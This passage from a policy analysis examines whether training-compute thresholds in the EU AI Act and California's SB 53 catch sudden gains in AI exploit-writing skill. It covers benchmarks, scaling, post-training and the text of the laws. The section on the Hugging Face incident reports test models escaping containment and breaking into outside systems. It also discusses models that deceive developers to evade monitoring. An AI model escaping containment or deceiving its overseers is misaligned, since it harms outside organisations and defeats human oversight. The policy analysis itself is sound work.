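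Glasswing partners were more impressed. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, though these included OpenAI's. Epoch believes that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and better judged which vulnerabilities were serious. Both improvements may come partly from its skill at exploitation, which lets it check its own findings.

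A model's ability to find vulnerabilities can differ from its ability to exploit them. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting them. A test that combined both skills in one score would have obscured that difference.

### How long a task can a model complete?

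AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, defining length as the time a human expert would need. Using a collection of self-contained exercises, it estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

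The faster trend holds up fairly well. Leaving out any single earlier model gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5.0 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. So cyber skill was already improving very quickly before Mythos Preview, and some of the alarm in April was about a level of skill that models would soon have reached anyway.

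It is harder to say how far Mythos Preview exceeded the trend, because AISI's exercises were close to saturation. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could estimate the length of task that models could complete only because it limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeeded too often for the calculation to work. AISI has also found that raising the limit changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

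### A single step or a faster pace?

AISI could not tell at the time whether the two models were a one-time break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Results from Anthropic's next models suggest a one-time jump. Mythos 5, released in June, was far ahead of the company's general-release model, Claude Opus 4.8, but by Anthropic's account only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model met or exceeded the cyber performance of Mythos 5.

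The results for OpenAI's models look different. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, requires a model to plan and carry out a long attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29 percent of its runs and Mythos 5 in 37 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular also tested the two OpenAI models on 226 challenges involving real, current software and hardware. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86, though neither solved any in the hardest group.

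By September, Astra had scored twice as high as Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench. If the spring jump had been a freak result, the best models should have stayed near Mythos Preview's level until the old trend caught up, around November. The leading models therefore did not return to the old trend. They may have jumped to a higher level and kept improving at the old pace, or the pace may have increased. These scores fit either explanation, and ExploitBench, one of the better tests for distinguishing them, can no longer do so because scores have already reached its maximum.

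### Was it a break in trend at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took a middle position in *Claude Mythos #3*. Mythos Preview is larger than Anthropic's Opus models, and larger models tend to be more capable. Mowshowitz judged its abilities to be about what one would expect given its size and the time since the previous release. But AI developers had recently gained little from making models bigger, and he considered Anthropic's renewed success with larger models to be itself a break in trend.

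This explanation fits Anthropic's account. Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic's index of general capability also rose faster than before with this model. It is therefore unclear how narrow the jump was, even though exploit development clearly improved faster than its own earlier trend.

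Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who thought the progress was mostly continuous. Scores on Cybench had climbed from 17 to 100 percent over eighteen months. Alexander argued that a badly chosen test can make any steady progress look sudden, much as Schaeffer and colleagues had argued about emergent abilities.

Results from AISI's first simulated network support this. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the early version of Mythos Preview completed 22. The gain in steps was moderate, but complete attacks rose from none to three in ten attempts.

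Harsh scoring cannot explain the whole jump. Epoch's index gives partial credit on several of its benchmarks, including ExploitBench and the AISI networks, and Mythos Preview still came out about seven months ahead. Cybench is saturated, so its smooth climb is weaker evidence against a jump than it looks. Mowshowitz replied to Alexander that a large gain in the underlying skill had produced an unusually large gain in what the model could do in practice.

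Even if size explains the jump, a forecaster could have used it to predict the jump only by knowing before April that Anthropic was training a larger model and had worked out how to get better performance from the extra size. Anthropic attributes the model's gains to specific advances by its human researchers. It considers the details too sensitive to publish and has shared more of them only with outside reviewers.

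## Can a skill jump without a jump in training compute?

Claude Mythos Preview was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, so training it probably took more compute, and a well-placed compute threshold might have caught part of the change. But developers can also sharply improve a single skill with little or no additional training compute.

### What training compute predicts

Researchers call a model's average error in guessing the next token of unfamiliar text its loss. An equation called a scaling law describes how loss falls as training compute grows:

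loss = floor + k ÷ (training compute)^b

The floor is the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody could predict every word of a text. Researchers estimate the floor and the constants k and b from smaller training runs. If ten times the compute removes a fifth of the error above the floor, the next tenfold increase removes a fifth of what remains above it.

Loss is a good guide to general ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that AI systems get their intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that the other techniques mostly harness that intelligence.

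A model's loss is an average over many kinds of text, so a large change in one skill may barely change it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is about software attacks, and that a model's loss is 2.0 both on this material and on everything else. If its loss on the attack material halves, its overall loss falls from 2.0000 to 1.9999.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that researchers have shown scaling laws to hold only for loss. Results on practical tasks are often unclear. Code generation is an exception because performance follows a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities scale much more erratically. The curve for ordinary code is still a poor guide to how well a model can write exploits, because an exploit fails if any one of many steps goes wrong.

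### What 1 percent of a training run buys

A rule of thumb gives the compute used in pre-training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its guess, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

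6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's 10^26.

The formula counts tokens regardless of their content, so twenty trillion tokens of recipes would give the same total as twenty trillion tokens of code. It also doesn't measure how well the developer divides compute between parameters and tokens. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan recommended less growth in data than Hoffmann and colleagues did in 2022, when they found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this correction alone had the same effect as multiplying compute by up to 3.7, if developers really followed each recommendation.

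If the developer then spends another 1 percent of the original compute, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, on training the model to write exploits, the total rises from 2.40 × 10^25 to about 2.42 × 10^25. The model was already above the EU's threshold, and it would need more than three further runs of the original size to reach California's. The extra training would push a model over a threshold only if the model was already within 1 percent of it.

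One percent more training compute allows a lot of practice. If the model learns by trial and error, each token takes about eight operations per parameter, two to write it and six to learn from it. At that rate, the extra compute is enough for about 150 billion tokens, or 1.5 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each.

### Practice on tasks with clear answers

In reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. It is part of post-training, the stage after pre-training, so it doesn't change the loss measured at the end of pre-training. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point about Pachocki's proposal that developers use loss to set shared limits on progress (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

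OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pre-training loss, but their capabilities differ. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3 on an index of general capability, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores of 142.5 for o1 and 137 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

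A new flagship model can use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, as Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises.

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so it improves some skills more than others. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its general index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Exploit development is easy to check, since an attack either gains control of the program or fails. To improve this skill, a developer could turn old vulnerabilities into practice tasks and score the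 model's attempts automatically.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, so the 2026 jump is not a clear example of a skill improving through targeted practice. However, general coding practice might have had the same effect.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress happens after pre-training. It compares openly available reasoning models whose base models predicted text equally well, as measured by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. The models' general scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models (95 percent confidence interval: 35 to 75 percent), so about half of the usual progress continued without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov is not sure that the figure applies to the leading closed models, which have different training budgets and methods.

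Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, so some of the change may be specific to code. Even so, the figures make it hard to argue that pre-training has stopped producing gains.

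We can't tell from public data how much compute developers now spend on post-training. All the reinforcement learning for a leading model may take far more than 1 percent of its training compute. The EU AI Act counts this compute, so a very large reinforcement learning programme could put a smaller model over a threshold. But the compute total would not show whether the programme focused on software exploits or school chemistry problems.

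### Better data

A developer can also improve a skill by using better training text. It might remove poor material, add worked solutions, or have a stronger model write examples for a weaker one to imitate, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first.

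Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data might account for most gains in efficiency. It also gives an important role to algorithms that help more at larger scales, but leaves open whether either explanation is fully correct. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed for a given ability had fallen tenfold every year, the later model would have been about a million times more efficient, but their designs do not differ enough to explain such a gap. Developers have also spent billions of dollars on data and practice tasks, much of it aimed at what they want their models to do well.

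Other evidence points to a smaller effect. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data selection gives at most a threefold gain, and they call that figure highly uncertain. Epoch AI also notes that some studies found very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and artificial data. All of this evidence concerns general ability. A developer that concentrates its data on one skill should get a larger gain in that skill, but no public study has measured this for exploit development.

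### Better algorithms

A better algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of 57 school and professional subjects, although both were trained with the same amount of compute. From this and other models' results, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given score falls two- to fivefold each year. Such estimates usually include gains from better data as well as better algorithms, because outsiders cannot separate the two.

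If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, the ability that once took 10^26 FLOP will take:

10^26 ÷ g^(number of years)

Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the requirement halves every six to eight months. Epoch AI's essay offers a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the cheapest models to reach each level of ability, and gets 60 from a weighted average or 16 from a median. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

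| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after one year | Months until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, as extrapolated by Epoch AI | 2.2-fold | 4.5 × 10^25 | 34 |
| Halving every six to eight months | 2.8- to 4-fold | 2.5 to 3.5 × 10^25 | 20 to 27 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 1 × 10^25 | 12 |
| MIRI's weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 7 |

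Epoch AI's best guess is that a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in December 2025 could be matched with 10^25 by December 2026, and with 10^24 a year later. At the slow end of its interval, the first tenfold drop would take more than three years. The fast estimates call for particular caution because they are based on few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found by direct comparison that the compute needed for a given capability fell 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable.

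Algorithmic progress usually raises many skills together, so it is unlikely to cause a narrow jump by itself, but its effects can still be narrow. A general improvement that makes each step of an attack slightly more reliable can greatly increase the number of complete attacks, as in the earlier 30-step example. A new design can also suit one task especially well, as AlphaFold 2's did. Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as large an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2017 training budgets, the design the Transformer replaced would have needed about 77 times more compute to match it.

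### Better tools

A model can become more useful without further training. A developer may give it a web browser, a program for inspecting software, a place to keep notes, or instructions that divide a long task into stages. Any of these can remove the obstacle that made most attempts fail. For example, a model that understands a vulnerability but cannot test an exploit might improve abruptly once it can run the exploit and see what went wrong.

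The available measurement is old, from a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues that Hooker cites. The study estimated that a set of improvements made after training had the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On a task where tools brought a gain of that size, the example model would perform as if its developer had used between 1.2 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but its official total would still be 2.4 × 10^25.

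The figure covers more than tools, and it describes models that were much weaker than today's. Newer models may gain less from elaborate instructions because they can plan without them, or more from software because they can use it better. Evaluators can find out only by testing a model with the tools an attacker would have.

### More computation when the model runs

Users can also apply more compute to each task by letting a model think for longer, running it many times and keeping the best answer, or having many copies work together. A model that writes a working exploit in only 4 percent of its attempts will very probably produce at least one in 100 attempts. Repeated attempts require some way to recognise a successful one, so they work best on the same kinds of task as reinforcement learning.

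OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, shows how far this can go. In September 2026, as OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains, an internal system proved that the equations can develop a singularity, a point at which the solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours:

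10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours ≈ 100 agent-years

A single agent working day and night would have had to start this work around 1926. None of it would appear in a count of training compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared threshold rules, including those in the EU Act and the 2023 US executive order, and found that none imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model.

Adding run-time compute to the training total would not solve the problem, because a well-organised effort on a single task can achieve a great deal with compute that would barely change the total. OpenAI's model may have been quite different from the example model, but suppose that 10,000 copies of the example model had done the work, each writing 50 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter for each token, they would have used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.25 percent of the training compute. Reading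 long documents would increase this, perhaps several times over, but the sum would still be small compared with the training compute.

### Hooker's argument, two years later

In July 2024, Hooker, who headed the model developer Cohere's research group, Cohere For AI, called training-compute thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. The 2023 US executive order and the EU AI Act had recently made training compute the main test of which models needed scrutiny. Hooker argued that nobody had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number, and that the relationship between compute and risk was changing too quickly for a fixed number to stay useful.

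Much of the evidence came from small models. The 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score from models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Hooker also listed improvements that thresholds left out, including tools, longer reasoning and access to outside documents. Code and biology models typically needed less compute than general language models.

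Hooker's warning about gains outside pre-training has held up best. OpenAI released o1 later in 2024, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning soon became central to progress at the leading companies. Hooker was also right that small models would keep improving. Puri found a tenfold fall in the model size needed for a given score, using a later version of the same kind of leaderboard comparison.

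Other parts of the essay look weaker now. Hooker thought the next significant efficiency gain would probably require an entirely different architecture, but developers have since made large gains by improving the data and training for existing kinds of models. The essay also described diminishing returns to compute. Since then, Mythos Preview, a larger model, has made unusually large gains, and OpenAI's loss has begun to fall faster. Neither case proves that compute was the cause, but both are evidence against the view that scaling no longer brings large gains.

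Hooker also objected that the thresholds applied to almost no existing models and so ignored present risks. For the lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, that objection soon became outdated. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and raised the concern that regulators would have too many to examine. Anthropic still trained most of its 2026 models below the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

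As a replacement, Hooker proposed a threshold that moves with the field. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The EU's poverty line, set at 60 percent of median income, moves in a similar way. This approach would keep the number of models regulators must examine manageable, but it would help with narrow jumps only if the index gave enough weight to the skill that jumped.

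### Do the largest gains still need large developers?

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that regulators mainly need to find the most advanced models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones but argues that the leading language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". New dangers should therefore appear first in models above a high threshold.

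GPT-5 and o3 cast doubt on the word "consistently", because GPT-4.5 appears to have used more training compute than GPT-5 and had a lower loss than o3. But OpenAI, one of the richest developers, made all these models, so a threshold that covered GPT-4.5 would have drawn regulators' attention to the right company.

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern to continue. They trained small models with old and new methods and measured how much compute each needed. Most of the improvements they tested had modest effects that stayed about the same at every scale, but the Transformer's advantage over the older design grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss was lowered. A small laboratory can copy such an algorithm and still get much less from it than a company with a large training budget.

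The evidence is thin for such a large conclusion. As Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the study extrapolated their results to 10^23. The experiments also left out gains from post-training and better data, which may be easier to copy. DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. Still, the richest companies can buy more practice tasks, hire more specialists and run more agents, and very few organisations could run 10,000 on one problem. A small developer is more likely to reproduce a new skill than to reach it first, though a specialised model can lead its field with little compute, as AlphaFold 2 did.

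Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, therefore treat compute as one tool among many, supplemented by capability tests, rather than choosing between the two kinds of threshold. They also recommend research on effective compute, which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency of its algorithms and data. If the example model's algorithms and data were four times as efficient as those of a reference year, its effective compute would be 9.6 × 10^25.

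Adjusting the compute count by a single multiplier based on average ability would correct for general progress, but it would miss the effect of specialised training, as the raw count does. The developer would need a separate multiplier for exploit development, and could estimate it only by testing how well the model writes exploits. A regulator would then already have the test result, which is a more direct basis for a threshold.

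## Did the compute thresholds in law cover the models of 2026?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed this in December and said some of those models were at the frontier, meaning among the most capable of their time. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one that used more than 10^26 FLOP, and laws in New York and Illinois use the same figure. So some of the year's leading models did not count as frontier models under any of the three laws.

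The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. The laws also differ in what a developer must do after crossing a threshold, which matters at least as much as where the threshold is set.

### Four laws compared

| Law | Compute line | Developers covered | Main duties | Models below the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, including later improvement and artificial training data | Those that supply general-purpose models in the EU | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The Commission can designate a model |
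| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | All: a basic report at release, incident reports. Large: a published safety framework | Officials cannot add a model; incident reports are voluntary |
| New York, RAISE Act (amended) | 10^26 FLOP | Much as in California | Much as in California, with 72 hours to report an incident | The statute fixes the line |
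| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus yearly outside audits | The statute fixes the line |

The EU Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm across the Union. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider the model's test results, autonomy and number of users. This power might cover a model that improved suddenly in one narrow domain with little compute, but only after somebody had noticed the improvement.

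No California official has a similar power. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, with its first report due by January 1, 2027. Only the Legislature can change the definition. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered. Lawmakers replaced this power with the yearly report, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. To meet opponents' concerns, they also dropped a requirement for independent audits and raised the revenue threshold.

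New York's and Illinois's laws are so similar to California's that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three as a de facto national standard. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), finds only one prominent difference, the Illinois audits. But the New York and Illinois laws came too late for the models of 2026. Illinois's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its requirements for safety frameworks and audits start a year later. New York's amended law also takes effect in January 2027. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, California's was the only one of the three state laws in force.

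### Leading models below 10^26

McCandlish doesn't name any models in the post, so it doesn't show whether Mythos Preview was above the threshold. The post is still the strongest evidence on the question, because a founder of the company can look up a closed model's training compute, while outsiders can only estimate it. But it covers only one company, and the legal totals could be higher than McCandlish's figures if those figures leave out some of the later training that counts under SB 53.

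SB 53 makes a company a "frontier developer" once it trains one model above 10^26 FLOP, but most of the duties apply only to its models above that threshold, called frontier models. The company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents that involve one. The law only encourages it to report incidents involving its other models. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework for its frontier models. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview. Another company could release an equally capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, publish nothing about its dangers, and still comply with SB 53.

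The whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of the statute, because they apply to any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds. Suppose a safety tester at such a company sees a sudden gain in a model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and reasonably believes that the model poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The company may not punish the tester for telling the attorney general. This is one of the few ways the law could help officials learn of a jump in a model below the compute threshold, and it depends on an employee who is willing to come forward.

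Lawmakers expected some danger from models below the threshold. In the statute's opening findings, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. They did not mention the case McCandlish described, in which one of the largest developers builds frontier models with less compute than the threshold. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he argued that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. The law he signed a year later kept the same threshold of 10^26.

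### Specialised models and borrowed ones

All four laws apply only to general-purpose models. California defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Illinois adopted the same three conditions. AlphaFold 2, which only predicts protein structures, would therefore have been exempt even if DeepMind had used 10^27 FLOP to train it.

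A company could make the same argument about a model built only to attack software. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came from general improvements, so such a model may be hard to build from scratch. Starting from somebody else's general-purpose model would be easier.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and lets anyone download it. A small company then uses 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, 1 percent as much, to train it to write exploits. The original developer is covered, but it tested the model before it had this new skill. California law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so on a plain reading the small company is not one.

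A narrow jump that comes from a small amount of extra training would normally escape the EU rules too. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute. This exempts thousands of firms that make small adjustments to existing models. But the rule rests on the assumption that such training makes only a small difference to what a model can do, which is false for a narrow jump.

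### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, and those did not trigger the law either.

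State officials said that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
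- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A break-in at a software company does not normally injure anybody, and it falls far short of a catastrophic risk, which under SB 53 must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The rule on deception fits best because the models got out of an environment that OpenAI was using to contain them, but a model can escape through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. The rule also exempts behaviour during a test designed to bring it out.

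This explanation holds however much compute the two models used. If they used more than 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI still had no duty to report what the models did. If they used less, the law exempted them for two separate reasons. The incident therefore shows a gap in California's definition of an incident, but it is not evidence that the compute threshold was in the wrong place.

OpenAI's proposals fit this reading. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Constantin's list of the proposed changes does not include a lower compute threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Newsom should have accepted the broader SB 1047 instead.

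In November, California published its own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, prepared by the state's Government Operations Agency with help from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. It followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped from test environments and attacked outside platforms. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the review recommends that the state set minimum safety standards instead of leaving them to companies. Companies would need independent testing during training, development and release, and would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

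Independent testing during training would be especially useful for catching a narrow jump, because the new skill exists before the model goes on sale. But the recommendations in the governor's announcement do not include a new compute threshold.

### What happens after a model crosses the line

Crossing a compute threshold only triggers a series of duties, and a regulator will learn of a sudden jump in one narrow domain only if one of those duties leads someone to find it.

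In the EU, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate the model and assess its systemic risks. The Commission's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, lists four risks that every assessment must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence. The code's description of cyber offence includes automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation, so it covers the skill that jumped in 2026.

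The assessment can still miss the jump. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, scores rose more than tenfold on ExploitGym but made what looked like ordinary progress on CyberGym. Both test cyber skill, so a developer that used only CyberGym could truthfully report that it had assessed the risk. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, which might give the Commission grounds to object. But in early April 2026, every public exploit benchmark was too easy for Mythos Preview, so even the state of the art was inadequate.

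The gap between the early and later versions of Mythos Preview showed that the date of an assessment also matters. Signatories of the EU code promise to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, as well as a full assessment before launch. These tests reduce the risk of relying on an out-of-date result if at least one is run after the skill has appeared.

EU duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines began on August 2, 2026. In April 2026, the Commission therefore could not yet have fined a developer for overlooking the jump in exploit development. Fines can now reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

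The EU Act applies to models that a company supplies in the Union, whether or not it charges for them. A developer that at first shares a new model only with partners outside the EU can therefore delay most of its duties under the Act, even though a thief could copy the model in the meantime. This matters for restricted releases like that of Mythos Preview.

California's duties are lighter, and its definition of catastrophic risk fits the 2026 jump poorly. The definition covers a model that gives people expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model itself acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal has a model write an exploit and then personally directs the attack, the attack is arguably outside the definition, however much damage it does. A model that attacks a whole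 network by itself, as Mythos Preview did in the AI Security Institute's tests, comes much closer to meeting it.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose them. A company could comply by testing only for fully autonomous attacks. It would then have no legal duty to test exploit development separately, although a large gain in that skill could greatly help human attackers.

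The reporting schedule is also loose. A large developer may publish its assessment results on the day it releases the model. For models it uses internally, it sends the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Three months is long compared with the seven months by which Epoch AI estimates Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. Even after an alarming result, the developer need not hold the model back unless its own framework requires it. If it breaks its framework, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

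The outside audits in Illinois will not necessarily catch a sudden jump in one domain. According to the law firm Clark Hill, auditors will check whether a company has substantially complied with the law and whether its internal controls are adequate. They could confirm that a company had run every test in its framework and still miss a jump if those tests were too easy to show it.

Some of this looseness is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The law lets companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safety practices and publish their findings, while public bodies check the claims. On that view, California should judge the law partly by how much the state learns from it. But the law requires none of this evidence for models below the compute threshold, which in 2026 included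 some of the best models in the world.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds want them only as a first filter and do not expect them to detect danger. Heim and Koessler take this position, as does *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI. Heim and Koessler add that a threshold should not decide by itself which safeguards a model needs.

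*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, gave more qualified support. It described training compute as the most attractive cost-based threshold, but advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes. Lawmakers partly did so in SB 53 by adding the revenue threshold for the heavier duties. However, that threshold applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so it does not bring in models that used too little compute.

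SB 53 also gives the Department of Technology criteria for any new definition. Developers should, if possible, be able to tell before training whether the definition applies to them. It should be simple to apply, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Training compute meets all three criteria fairly well, but a test of exploit development doesn't easily meet any. A developer can run the test only on an existing model, experts may disagree about the result, and an outsider needs access to the model to repeat it.

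These are good reasons to use compute as a filter, but the filter still has to select the right models. Selecting a harmless model leads only to an unnecessary test, but if the filter excludes a dangerous one, a regulator may get no warning at all. McCandlish's disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 excludes some models that were plainly worth examining. Either the threshold is too high or compute has become a poor guide to which models are at the frontier. Legislators have so far mostly acted on the first explanation, since a number is easier to change than the basis of a law.

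### Should the American line fall to 10^25?

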